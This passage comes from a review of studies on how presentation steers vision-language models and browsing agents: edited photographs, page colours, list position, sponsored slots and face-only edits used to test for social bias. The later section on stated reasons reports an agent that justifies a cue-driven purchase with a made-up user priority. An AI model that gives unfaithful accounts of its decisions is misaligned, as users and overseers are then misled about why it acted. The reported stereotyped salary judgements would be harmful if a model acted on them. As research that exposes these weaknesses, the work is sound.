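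If the order had depended on the objects themselves, the left side would have come first in about half of the pictures. Each model started on the left in all but three of 100 pictures, so it must have done so in both versions of at least 47 pairs. The effect of position is very clear, but the 97% applies only to these two models.

Chaudhary and colleagues asked seven models to describe the picture from left to right and then from right to left, and subtracted the length of the second reply from that of the first. They also tried a prompt that required a structured reply with a separate description for each side. The table gives the average difference in characters.

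| Model | Simple instruction | Structured reply |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | +472.8 | +33.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | +393.5 | +41.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +81.1 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +54.3 | +41.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +43.0 | −30.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +14.0 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | +3.3 | −1.9 |

The researchers treat a positive difference in length as a bias towards the left. But a longer reply could describe both sides in more detail, and its total length doesn't show which side came first or received more attention. Counting the words about each object would be a better measure. The structured prompt evened out the lengths for the InternVL models, as one might expect from a form with a space for each side. It was less reliable on pairs of dense screenshots, where Gemini's difference grew from −33.9 to −115.9 characters.

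The cause of the left-first order is also unclear. AIN was built from an existing model and received the same English prompt, so its result is weak evidence about a model trained on Arabic from the start. The guidelines for two large image-description datasets contain no left-first rule, but the people who wrote the descriptions may still have started on the left.

Causal attention is a weak explanation for left-right effects. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) notes that image tokens usually run row by row, from left to right, and that the first token can't attend to the later ones. If a model processes two side-by-side photographs as one picture in this order, the top row of the right-hand photograph comes before nearly all of the left-hand one. The causal mask therefore separates top from bottom far more than left from right. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) moved a key image around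 a larger picture and found that the models could identify the relevant region wherever it was, which suggests that location effects arise after the vision encoder.

A description has to start somewhere, so starting on the left is an error only when the user asks for the opposite order. On most of the screenshot pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B started on the left even when instructed to go from right to left.

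The order could also matter if another program keeps only the first sentence of a description or acts on the first object in it. It might affect a choice between two products in one picture, since the description of the left product would already be in the model's input when it wrote about the right one. Chaudhary and colleagues didn't test choices between products. Doing so would require showing each pair in both arrangements.

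## Edited photographs of products, houses, hotels and job candidates

A shopping assistant built on a VLM might have to choose between two lamps from their photographs, which a seller can change without changing the lamp itself. To measure how much such changes matter, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, edited pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates to make them more appealing, then had nine VLMs choose between edited and unedited pictures.

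### Four kinds of choice

Each task had 100 images. The products came from a public collection of Amazon listings and covered 20 categories, such as lamps, wallets and shoes. The houses came from a dataset for estimating house prices, and the researchers used only those priced within half a standard deviation of the mean. The hotel pictures showed rooms and lobbies. An image generator produced the pictures of job candidates, who were not real people and had no CVs.

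Every image had three versions: the original, a version after one edit, and an optimised version after many rounds of editing. Google's image-editing model, Nano Banana, made the edits. It had also enlarged all the originals and made them square, so every image the VLMs compared had been through the model at least once. This only partly rules out a preference for the look of generated images, because the optimised versions went through the model many more times. A fuller control would be to edit the originals the same number of times with a neutral instruction.

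In each test, the VLM received two pictures and a short instruction, such as to act as a shopping agent and recommend one of two products. The pictures showed different items, for example an edited photograph of one lamp and the original photograph of another. Differences between the items should largely average out over many pairs. The VLM received each pair in both orders, and the main results leave out the pairs on which its choice changed with the order.

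Leaving out inconsistent pairs, where the model's choice depends on the order of the pictures, makes preferences look stronger. Suppose a model picks the edited picture in both orders for 60 of 100 pairs, picks the original in both orders for 20, and is inconsistent on the remaining 20. Without the inconsistent pairs, the edited picture wins 75% of the time. If each inconsistent pair counts as half a win for each picture, the edited picture wins 70%.

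### From choices to utilities

Cherep and colleagues describe a model's choices as if every image had a hidden score, called its utility, and the image with the higher utility usually won. The probability of choosing image a over image b is

P(a over b) = σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the two utilities are equal, the probability that the model picks option a is 0.5. If the model picks option a 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the utility gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

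Utility gaps add up. If one edit raises a picture's utility by 1.1 over the original and a second edit adds another 1.1, the model chooses the edited picture over the original with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The first edit raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and the second raises it from 0.75 to 0.9, although both add the same amount of utility. Adding 5 to every utility would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps. The utility summarises choices and need not match any number inside the model.

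### Searching for edits that win

The first edit used a plain instruction, such as "Make this product more appealing to shoppers", and an order to keep the product itself unchanged. Optimisation then refined the instruction over 10 to 30 rounds. In a typical round, a VLM compared two versions of the same picture, picked one and explained what would have made it choose the other. A language model turned this feedback into a new editing instruction, which the editor applied. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge throughout.

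The researchers tried three versions of this procedure:

- VisualTextGrad (VTG) revises the instruction in response to written criticism. A new picture doesn't have to beat the previous one.
- VisualFeedbackDescent (VFD) keeps a new picture only if it beats the current best in both orders.
- Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO) has two pictures compete before three judges with differently worded prompts. It rewrites the loser in several ways, puts the best result back into the contest and stops when the votes are nearly even.

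CVPO needed 17.4 rounds on average, VFD 24.9 and VTG always 30.

### How far the choices moved

A single edit raised the choice probability by an average of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 across the nine models, depending on the task and method. Optimisation with CVPO or VFD often added another 0.1 to 0.3, while VTG sometimes added almost nothing. The table gives the CVPO results for all four tasks, with human results for comparison.

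| | Original | One edit | Optimised | One edit over original (estimate) | Optimised over original (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.224 | 0.571 | 0.734 | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 0.246 | 0.565 | 0.715 | 72% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.265 | 0.532 | 0.723 | 69% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.273 | 0.533 | 0.706 | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.284 | 0.561 | 0.699 | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.290 | 0.544 | 0.702 | 67% | 76% |
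| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.304 | 0.564 | 0.679 | 67% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.304 | 0.536 | 0.677 | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.326 | 0.568 | 0.673 | 66% | 72% |
| People | 0.289 | 0.588 | 0.663 | 70% | 74% |

The first three columns are averages over opponents. The figure for originals combines their comparisons with once-edited and with optimised pictures, so the three numbers in a row add up to about 1.5 instead of 1 and don't directly show how often an optimised picture beats an original. The last two columns estimate that rate from the utility formula, assuming each version was compared with the other two equally often. The rows don't add up to exactly 1.5, so the estimates could be a few points off.

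By these estimates, most of the advantage over the original comes from the first edit. Qwen3-VL would choose a once-edited picture over an original 74% of the time, and all the later rounds together raise that to only 82%. A seller could therefore get most of the benefit by typing one sentence into an image editor.

The edits also affect models they were not optimised against. Gemini 3 Flash was the only judge during optimisation, but the edited pictures shifted the choices of Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o slightly more than those of Gemini 3 Flash.

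A separate test compared the final pictures from the three methods with one another. Qwen3-VL chose CVPO's pictures 77.1% of the time, but the alternatives were also optimised pictures, so this figure doesn't measure how CVPO's pictures compare with the originals. Seven of the nine models chose CVPO's pictures most often. The two Claude models chose VFD's pictures more often than CVPO's, though the difference was significant only for Claude Haiku 4.5. All nine models chose VTG's pictures least often, between 13.1% and 31.0% of the time.

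### People preferred the edited pictures too

The researchers ran three experiments with 154 people in total. In the first, 64 people each made 30 choices between original, once-edited and optimised pictures. With CVPO, the probability of a picture being chosen rose from 0.289 for originals to 0.663 for optimised versions. This shift is about the same as in the two Claude models and slightly larger than in GPT-5.2. The comparison may understate how much the edits influenced people relative to the models, because the human results include every choice, while the model results leave out inconsistent ones.

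Candidates' pictures moved people most, from 0.186 to 0.721 with CVPO. Product pictures moved them least, from 0.380 to 0.604.

If people also prefer the edited pictures, the models' choices are not obviously mistakes. Someone who books a hotel partly for its atmosphere may want an assistant that responds to warm light. Good photographs can also be a useful signal when they take effort, since a seller who bothers with them may be more careful in other ways. But they stop being a useful signal once anyone can produce them in seconds.

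Sellers can still exploit a shared preference. Suppose a model would normally choose each of two equally good lamps half the time. If only one seller edits the photograph, the model chooses that lamp perhaps three-quarters of the time, and the buyer gains nothing. If both sellers edit, the advantage disappears, but each has a reason to keep editing. An assistant that chooses for thousands of customers also applies the same preference every time, whereas thousands of separate shoppers would differ more in taste.

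Models and people differed in the second experiment. Fifty people compared the final pictures from the three methods and hardly distinguished between them (52% for CVPO, 51% for VTG and 48% for VFD). The experiment was too small to detect minor differences, as Cherep and colleagues acknowledge, but it would surely have revealed a gap as large as Qwen3-VL's between CVPO and VTG.

One plausible reason is that VFD and CVPO select pictures by having a VLM choose between them, while VTG does not. The first two methods would then pick up features that VLMs in particular respond to, as well as qualities that appeal to everyone. Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, found a related gap between models and people in a different task, judging whether an image persuasively supports a given message. VLMs only partly reproduced human judgements. They often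 called an image persuasive because it contained visual cues that can persuade, even when people disagreed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was not enough to fix this.

### What the editor changed

To find out what the winning edits had in common, Cherep and colleagues had a VLM list the differences between each original and its optimised version. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, then grouped and summarised the summaries until a handful of themes remained. All three methods led to similar themes. The table separates the main themes that change only the picture from those that also change what it appears to offer.

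| Task | Mostly the picture | Arguably the thing on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Furnished rooms or gardens as background, golden light, props | Opened products with cash and cards inside, changed materials |
| Houses | Twilight skies, lit windows, no parked cars | Pools, patios, outdoor kitchens, new siding, missing power lines |
| Hotels | Amber light, warmer colours | Velvet and marble furniture, indoor trees, fireplaces, large windows |
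| Candidates | Office backgrounds, head-and-shoulders framing | Suits in place of casual clothes, glasses, smiles, restyled hair |

To test whether the listed changes had swayed the models, the researchers wrote CVPO's themes for each task into a single instruction and applied it in one edit. The new pictures did almost as well as the optimised ones for hotels and houses, and slightly better for candidates. For products, they did worse than pictures made by simply asking for a more appealing image. Cherep and colleagues suggest that one list of themes may not suit 20 different kinds of product.

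This confirms that the themes, taken together, matter at least for houses, hotels and job candidates. It doesn't show which themes matter, because every instruction combined light and setting with changes to furniture, buildings or clothes.

### Is a swimming pool presentation?

When an edit adds a pool to a picture of a house, choosing that house isn't presentation bias if a pool is worth having and the picture is the model's only evidence. The edit changes the content, so it may also change the right choice. The same applies to adding a fireplace to a hotel room or removing power lines from a street. The edited pictures are inaccurate, but a model that receives only the picture has no way to detect that.

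Cherep and colleagues concede part of this. They count an image as unchanged if it still shows the same core object or scene, and they allow changes to attributes and minor amenities. They accept that some of these changes may offer real benefits, which would make the choice partly rational, and that it is hard to determine how much. They defend allowing the changes on the grounds that sellers could make the same ones to pictures on real platforms. That is a good reason to study the edits as a form of manipulation, but adding a pool that doesn't exist still changes more than the presentation.

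In a lay summary of *Visual Persuasion* for the conference that published it, the researchers state that the edits never change the actual object, but their own list of themes includes changed materials on products and new siding on houses. CVPO's prompts for proposing edits asked for "substantive changes" rather than small, superficial ones, but also required the editor to keep the identity of the house, hotel space, product or person exactly as it was.

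The researchers relied mainly on instructing Nano Banana to preserve identity, which they say it generally did, and they report a validation in an appendix. But the identity check tests whether two pictures show the same underlying thing. A house with a new pool is still the same house, so even a perfect result wouldn't answer the objection.

Edits that open a product are a different case, because the editor had only a photograph of the closed product and had to invent the interior. Edits that turn a product to show another side also invent what they show. A buyer would have good reason to prefer a real photograph of an open wallet, since it would show how many cards the wallet holds without changing the wallet itself.

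Clothes are harder to classify. A suit doesn't change what a candidate can do, but an employer might reasonably treat choosing to wear one as evidence of judgement. Clothing and hair can also indicate a person's social group, so judging candidates by them may be unfair.

The best way to separate presentation from substance would be to change only the light, or only the crop, and leave every object in place. None of the study's seven experiments does this. The results show that plausible edits strongly affect what VLMs choose, but not how much of the effect would remain without the added amenities and new clothes. People's choices shifted less for products, which might hint that such additions matter, since product edits more often left the product itself unchanged. It could equally mean that people had firmer preferences about lamps and shoes than about strangers' faces.

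### A yellow frame and newer models

Drawing a frame around a product is a simpler edit and comes closer to changing only the presentation. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) showed VLMs pictures of shop shelves with 12 products each, one of which had a yellow frame drawn around it. The frame multiplied that product's share of the choices by 4.4 to 5.8. A product with an even share of 8.3% would then be chosen 37% to 48% of the time.

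The frame doesn't change the product, but a model might take it as a sign that the user means that item, much as a filled-in bubble suggests that somebody has chosen an answer. Subtler changes had weaker effects. Drawing a pack about 30% larger multiplied its share by 1.4 for Qwen3.8-Flash, though the low end of the uncertainty range is close to no effect.

Kim and colleagues also changed the camera angle, mirrored the shelf and turned it on its side. The models' preferences among the products mostly stayed the same. This is reassuring for pictures of a whole shelf, where every product undergoes the same change, but it is little evidence of how models choose between two photographs when only one seller has picked a flattering angle.

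Kim and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash, which are newer than the models in *Visual Persuasion*, which tested models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their experiment also used shelves instead of pairs and a frame instead of an improved photograph, so it does not replicate the earlier one. Still, their results make it unlikely that only the older models were sensitive to how a product looks on screen.

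Another limit of *Visual Persuasion* is that it gave the models no prices, reviews or CVs, so they had to choose between two pictures by appearance alone. When Kim and colleagues added price tags, the models could read 99% to 100% of the prices correctly, but they favoured cheaper products only after the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget. Extra information may therefore do little to reduce the influence of an attractive photograph unless the prompt tells the model to use it. On a real website, the page layout would also influence the choice.

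### Making the two pictures more alike

One remedy for uneven presentation is to make the pictures more alike before the VLM chooses, which Cherep and colleagues call image normalisation. Another model compares the two pictures and writes instructions for removing each important visual difference while keeping the product, building or person the same. The image editor applies the instructions, and the VLM chooses between the results. The process can run more than once, which makes sense because the optimised edits also built up over many rounds.

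The researchers tested one pass and three passes on pairs of original and optimised pictures. Three passes brought the models' choices closer to an even split than one pass or none, but the models still somewhat preferred the optimised pictures. In the third human experiment, 40 people also chose the optimised pictures less often after three passes.

Normalisation made the models' choices change more often when the pictures swapped places. This is partly expected if normalisation works, since position can decide a choice between two nearly equivalent pictures. For a user, though, the order of the pictures may replace their styling as an arbitrary influence on the choice. Reporting a tie when the two orders disagree would avoid this.

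Normalisation has a more serious drawback. Measurements of visual similarity showed that it moved the optimised pictures back towards their originals, but it also gave the originals some features of the edited pictures, so an honest seller's photograph might gain fake furniture from a competitor's picture.

Normalisation can also erase real differences between items. The two pictures in a pair showed different items, and the model was instructed to find all important differences, including objects and features. If only one house has a pool, a thorough normaliser would remove the pool from its picture or add one to the other. The choice would then become more even because the model had lost a good reason to prefer one house.

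Converting each picture separately to a fixed style, such as a plain background and neutral light for every product, would at least keep one competitor's features from appearing in another's picture. It would not remove a pool that a seller had edited in, since nothing in a single picture shows which features the seller added. To identify those features, the system needs facts from outside the picture, such as a list of amenities or an inspection report.

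## Web page design and the choices of browsing agents

A browsing agent is a program in which a model operates websites for a user. It receives the current page, picks an action such as scrolling, typing or clicking, receives the result, and repeats this until it has bought or found something. The page includes more than product photographs, and whoever builds it can change its colours and the sizes and order of the items without changing any facts about the products.

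### What the agent receives

An agent can receive a page as a screenshot, as code or as both. The full HTML is long, so some developers instead use the accessibility tree, a short text version of the page that browsers build for screen readers. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one form field takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the accessibility tree. The tree is incomplete, so some agents use it together with screenshots.

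A page's styling can affect an agent only if the input format includes it. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. The tree lists headings and links and marks which of them are visible or clickable, but it contains no colours or sizes, so a yellow background can't affect an agent that receives only the tree. Every agent receives the products in some order, because a text version also has to list one before another.

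### Forty-eight versions of one item

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, tested agents that work from screenshots. They saved pages of laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news on NPR. On each page they took the first item as the target and changed only its CSS, the code that controls appearance. Their 48 variants belong to eight families:

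- background colour
- text colour
- font family
- font size
- position, such as a banner or sidebar
- card size (the card is the box that holds the item)
- clarity, from sharpened to blurred
- order, with the item in the middle of the list or at the end

Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and OpenAI's Computer Use Agent (CUA) had to find the best laptop, hotel or article. Each agent saw 1,200 pixels of the page at a time and could scroll up or down. The researchers planned 50 runs per variant and used two measures:

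target click rate = runs in which the agent clicked on the target / all runs

target mention rate = runs in which the agent's written reasoning mentioned the target / all runs

A click counts if it lands inside the target's rectangle. Another language model judges whether the reasoning mentions the target.

OpenAI's agent clicked on the target in 36.4% of runs on the original pages (91 of 250) and in 49.6% when the target had an orange background (124 of 250). Each condition had 50 runs on each of five pages. The increase of 13.2 percentage points means about 36% more clicks for the seller.

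| Agent | Original | Most-clicked variant | Click rate with that variant | Target last on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CUA | 36.4% | Orange background | 49.6% | 0.8% |
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 24-pixel text | 40.9% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32% | Card 1.5 times as large | 68% | 12% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28% | Green background | 77% | 3% |

The most-clicked of 48 variants tends to look more effective than it is, because its lead is partly due to chance. The average across a group of similar variants is more reliable. Across seven background colours, the click rate rose by an average of 11.7 points, and the six variants that OpenAI's agent clicked most were all background variants.

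### Which families mattered

Yu and colleagues' statistics support only part of their conclusion that background colour, card size, position and the clarity of the whole card had strong effects, while fonts, text colour and the clarity of the item's image had minor ones.

There is good evidence that background colour affects agents' choices. In Wilcoxon tests, which check whether shifts tend to go in the same direction, six of the seven background colours had a significant effect at the 0.05 level. The evidence that putting an item last affects their choices is even stronger (p = 0.0003).

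The effect of card size is less certain. For the largest card, it fell just short of significance (p = 0.08), and the results differed between agents. Qwen's click rate was 10% with a shrunken card and 68% with the largest one, but UI-TARS clicked more often on the shrunken card (33%) than on the original. A card enlarged by half in both directions also has 2.25 times the area, so it catches more of the badly aimed clicks. It may also cover its neighbours or push them down the page.

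Blurring the whole card by one pixel cut the click rate of OpenAI's agent from 36.4% to 6.4%. This is probably mostly because the agent failed to read the card, since the mention rate also dropped from 64.8% to 36.4%.

Changing the font can affect agents in opposite directions. Arial lowered Qwen's click rate from 32% to 10% but raised GLM's from 28% to 56%. Averaging over the agents hides these effects, so it is misleading to call fonts minor. Text colour had some consistent effects, and the result for purple text (p = 0.001) was about as strong as those for the best backgrounds. In around 50 tests, chance alone would produce two or three p-values below 0.05, but rarely one as low as 0.001.

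Each page had only one target item, so even many runs can't show whether another laptop or hotel would gain as much. The target also always started at the top of the list. A coloured background might have a larger effect on a product further down, or none if the agent never scrolls that far.

### Order without styling

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models that read web pages only as HTML, without seeing them rendered. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the better product to the cart. The two products first differed in rating and price, then had equal ratings, and then had equal ratings and prices.

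With both equal, GPT-4.1 Nano was 92.7 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 50.5 points less likely. GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant effect. For several models, viewing order mattered much more when the products were otherwise matched. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the product it viewed second grew from an insignificant 2.0 points to 47.4. As with answers to questions about images, presentation seems to have the most influence when the options are close.

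In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used screenshots of a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly changed their badges, prices and ratings, then estimated how much each feature, including position, added to a product's utility U. With eight products, the utility formula from the photograph experiments becomes

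P(j) = exp(U_j) / (sum of exp(U_k) over all eight products)

If all eight products were identical, an agent without position bias would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply these rates instead:

| Agent | Top left | Top row, third column | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 23.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 12.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

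All three models favoured the top row, but no column was best for all of them. An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the bottom row, so the preference can change between model versions even if the shop stays the same.

Position bias appeared even without a screenshot. When Allouah and colleagues gave the models a plain ranked list of product data, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini favoured the third.

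### Appearance and information

The words on a badge add information about the product. In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 chose a typical product 10% of the time. An "Overall Pick" badge raised this to 19.9%, a rating 0.1 stars higher raised it to 20.3%, and a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8.0%. An agent has some reason to respond to a rating or an endorsement, even if it gives them too much weight, but no such reason to respond to an orange background.

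Cherep and colleagues also tested adding sentences such as "This product is a best seller!" When ratings and prices were equal, these sentences raised GPT-4o's rate of choosing a product by 62.1 points on average. In a separate test with 30 people and unmatched products, the effect was 9.9 points. These effects come from added content, so they provide little evidence about styling. The same is true of the discount banners in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), which strongly influenced agents and made them explore less.

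If a shop sorts its products by quality, being listed first is also a reasonable clue that a product is good. The mock shop's order was random, so position carried no information about quality, and the position effects found there are clear cases of presentation bias.

A sponsored slot changes both a product's label and its position on the page. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) moved a product that was not the best match for the user's request into a sponsored slot near the top of the results, keeping the products and their attributes the same. Before the move, agents visited the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they visited it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Agents were already visiting the product in most runs, so extra visibility cannot explain most of the increase in purchases. The position is the more likely cause, because the "Sponsored"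 label made agents less likely to choose a product in the mock shop.

### Do the stated reasons mention the feature?

Yu and colleagues use the target mention rate to explain why a variant attracts clicks. The rate measures whether the agent named the item, not whether it named the colour or size that made the difference. The prompt also required the agent to begin all its reasoning by describing every visible item, so a mention may mean only that the item was on the screen.

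The mention rate is therefore useful only for checking whether the agent reached the target item. When the target was last on the page, OpenAI's agent mentioned it in 14.8% of runs. In most of the other runs, it had probably chosen something else before scrolling that far.

The mention rate is a poor explanation for the effect of colour on clicks. The orange background raised the click rate of OpenAI's agent by 13.2 percentage points but its mention rate by only 2.0. For GLM, the green background raised clicks from 28% to 77%, while mentions fell slightly, from 41.4% to 39.8%. If both rates cover the same runs, GLM clicked on the item without mentioning it in at least 37% of them. With the item moved into the page header, GLM mentioned it in 92% of runs but clicked on it in only 14%.

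Cherep and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the deciding factors in the agents' reasoning. These factors broadly matched the measured effects of price, ratings and added sentences. But GPT-4o could only label a factor as price, rating, added sentence or "other", so the analysis could not show whether any agent cited tab order. The researchers also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model decides.

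Li and colleagues found a case in which the stated reason was wrong. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a request with two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, and changed only which came first. Of the products it inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. It explained that the user wanted to prioritise that preference, although the request did not rank the two. The cue was in the user's request rather than on the page, but the result shows that an agent can give a plausible reason for a choice influenced by an arbitrary cue.

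None of the results here show how often agents' reasoning mentions a colour or size that influenced their choice. A direct test would be to search the reasoning for any mention of the background in runs where a new background changed the choice. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a similar check and found almost no mention of the thicker boxes.

### Who gains

A seller can choose every colour and size on its own website, but a marketplace usually controls the product cards and their order, so it can sell prominence to sellers. *DECEPTICON* (2025) includes contrasting colours and button sizes among dark patterns, which are designs intended to manipulate users. A bright card could shift an agent's choice even if its designer did not intend to manipulate anyone.

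Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, express such advantages in money. They show a model two matched products, give one of them an advantage and raise its price until the model chooses it only half the time:

price-equivalent = smallest price increase at which the product's share of choices is 50% or less

Measuring an advantage as a share of price can separate advantages that otherwise look equal. When prices were the same, GPT-4o chose a product nearly every time if it had an extra neutral sentence, and every time if it had a strong claim about sales. But the neutral sentence was worth 2.0% of the price, while the sales claim was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product.

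The value of being listed first was at most 3.2% for models that reacted strongly to price, but 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two models that largely ignored price. Wording can also matter when the facts are the same. GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for a product described as one that 9 out of 10 buyers keep than for one that 1 out of 10 returns, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no preference.

These advantages leave the buyer paying a higher price or getting a worse product. In *CAVEAT*'s test shop, GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort always bought the best match when the page was neutral. When sponsored placement was the only change, it did so 63.3% of the time.

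### What sites and developers can do

A site can give every product the same background and card size, which removes differences in styling but not in order. Shuffling the list for each visitor spreads the advantage of being near the top among sellers, though each buyer still gets a partly arbitrary choice. Sorting by something the user asked for, such as price, would be better, because an agent's preference for the top of the list would then usually help the buyer.

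An agent developer can have the model compare products from text instead of screenshots. This removes the effect of colours but also loses any useful information in the pictures, and position bias remains. Telling models to "ignore position" barely reduced the bias in the mock shop. Repeating the comparison with the products in different orders would still reveal whether the model's choice changes with the order.

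Clear preferences from the user can reduce some influences on an agent's choices. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations, their effect nearly disappeared. But the agents tended to follow a stated preference and ignore almost everything else.

More reasoning also helps. When the test shop used all eight of its steering methods, including late fees and urgency messages, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best match 51.7% of the time with low reasoning effort and 90.0% with high effort. But in a much larger catalogue of 2,112 products, the model with high effort never found the best match in 50 runs. It stopped on the first of 88 result pages every time.

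Li and colleagues therefore built a harness, a program around the model that structures its work. The model first writes down a fixed list of the user's requirements. Before buying, it can call a tool that makes it show, using the pages it has visited, that it has searched enough and resolved any missing facts. In the large catalogue, the harness raised the rate of best purchases from 0% to 80.0%. With similar advice in the prompt instead, the rate reached only 13.3%, although the agent worked nearly as long. The checking tool alone raised it to 66.7%, so most of the benefit came from making the agent search further before it bought. In the smaller shop, with a different model, the harness took 2.3 times as many steps as the ordinary agent.

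## Telling presentation bias from social bias in hiring

Cherep and colleagues experimented with photographs of job candidates, keeping the person the same and changing the clothes and setting. A test for social bias has to vary the person's race or gender and keep everything else the same. Ordinary photographs rarely allow this, because the people in them differ in clothes, setting and lighting as well as in race and gender. If a model favours one group in such pictures, any of these differences could be the reason.

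### Changing only the face

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook). They used an image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, covering five racial groups and two genders, for a total of 480 images.

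| | Candidate-photo experiment | Face-only experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | The person | Clothes, pose, background, lighting |
| Changes | Clothes, hair, setting, framing | Facial signs of race and gender |
| What a consistent difference suggests | Presentation bias, unless the clothes count as content | Social bias |

The edits stayed mostly within the face, where the average pixel difference was 0.141, compared with 0.022 elsewhere. GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the images it checked. The control isn't perfect, since about 12% of the images had a different facial expression from most others made from the same photograph.

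In the first of three tasks, the models had to compare two versions of one photograph and choose who probably earned more, who was better educated, or whom they would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Chen and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and kept only consistent choices. They discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

Ten groups make 45 pairings. The table shows how often the favoured group in each pairing won, averaged over all 45. I converted these percentages from the study's measure of lopsidedness. A model with no preference would score about 56% rather than 50%, because chance alone puts one group ahead in most pairings.

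| Model | Earns more | Better educated | Easier to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

On income, the models favoured men over women. They often chose White men, and they chose nearly every other group over Black women. On asking for directions, the models favoured women.

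These figures come from a prompt that instructed the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that had learned a stereotype but never applied it to applicants would give the same answers. The task is therefore better evidence of what the models have learned about stereotypes than of how they would treat applicants.

### How the task changed the result

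In the second task, the model received one picture and chose a salary bracket or an education level. Salary answers were higher for men than for women, and mostly higher for White people than for other groups. Education answers were less consistent. GPT-5 had favoured men when comparing two pictures, but favoured women when judging one picture at a time.

The evidence for these gaps is also weaker. When Chen and colleagues resampled the source photographs to estimate the uncertainty, the gender gap was clearly different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the race gap in four. They also measured how far each group's distribution of answers was from the overall distribution, and this distance was above zero in all eight. But a distance can't be negative, so random variation alone would push it above zero.

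In the third task, the closest to hiring, the model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary based on an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. Each occupation had 80 portraits, and each portrait appeared with each of 50 biographies, giving 24,000 combinations across the six occupations. Across all occupations, race significantly affected the recommended salary for Llama (p < 0.001), but not for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) or Gemini (p = 0.47). Gender had no significant overall effect for any of the three models.

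There were still effects within some occupations. For example, Gemini's recommendations for cooks, nurses and teachers varied significantly with race, so the overall result doesn't show that its recommendations are independent of race.

The models made near-certain choices in the first task but had largely stopped doing so by the third. The biography may have given them something more relevant to use, or they may have behaved differently because the prompt no longer asked for society's stereotypes. The tasks differ in both respects, so the results can't separate the two explanations. An employer who wants to know how a screening system treats applicants should test it on the decision it will make.

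### Presentation effects in the same pictures

Chen and colleagues also used the face-only pictures to test for presentation bias. They mirrored the pictures, which changes nothing about the person, and about 18% of the salary answers changed. The published percentages are consistent with 14 changes among 77 pictures. The differences between groups did not change significantly, so mirroring seems to have affected individual answers without consistently helping one group. There is no baseline for how many answers would change if the same pictures were run again, although the models ran at temperature 0.

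Results from a second image editor were less reassuring. Chen and colleagues used it to remake the ten versions of 12 source photographs, then compared the direction of the gender gap in salary answers. For GPT-5, the direction was the same with both editors in all six occupations. For Gemini and Qwen, it was the same in only three of six, which is what chance would predict. Chen and colleagues consider the broad pattern stable, but these results give little support for any particular gap. The salary answers may depend on how an editor draws a face as well as on which group the face represents.

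Gemini's salary answers differed more between groups on an earlier collection of ordinary photographs than on the edited, face-only set. For Black people, the distance from the overall distribution was 19.4 on the ordinary photographs and 3.9 on the face-only set. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to context. If they are right, some of the apparent social bias in ordinary photographs is a response to clothes and settings. But the two collections also show different people, and the results for education were mixed.

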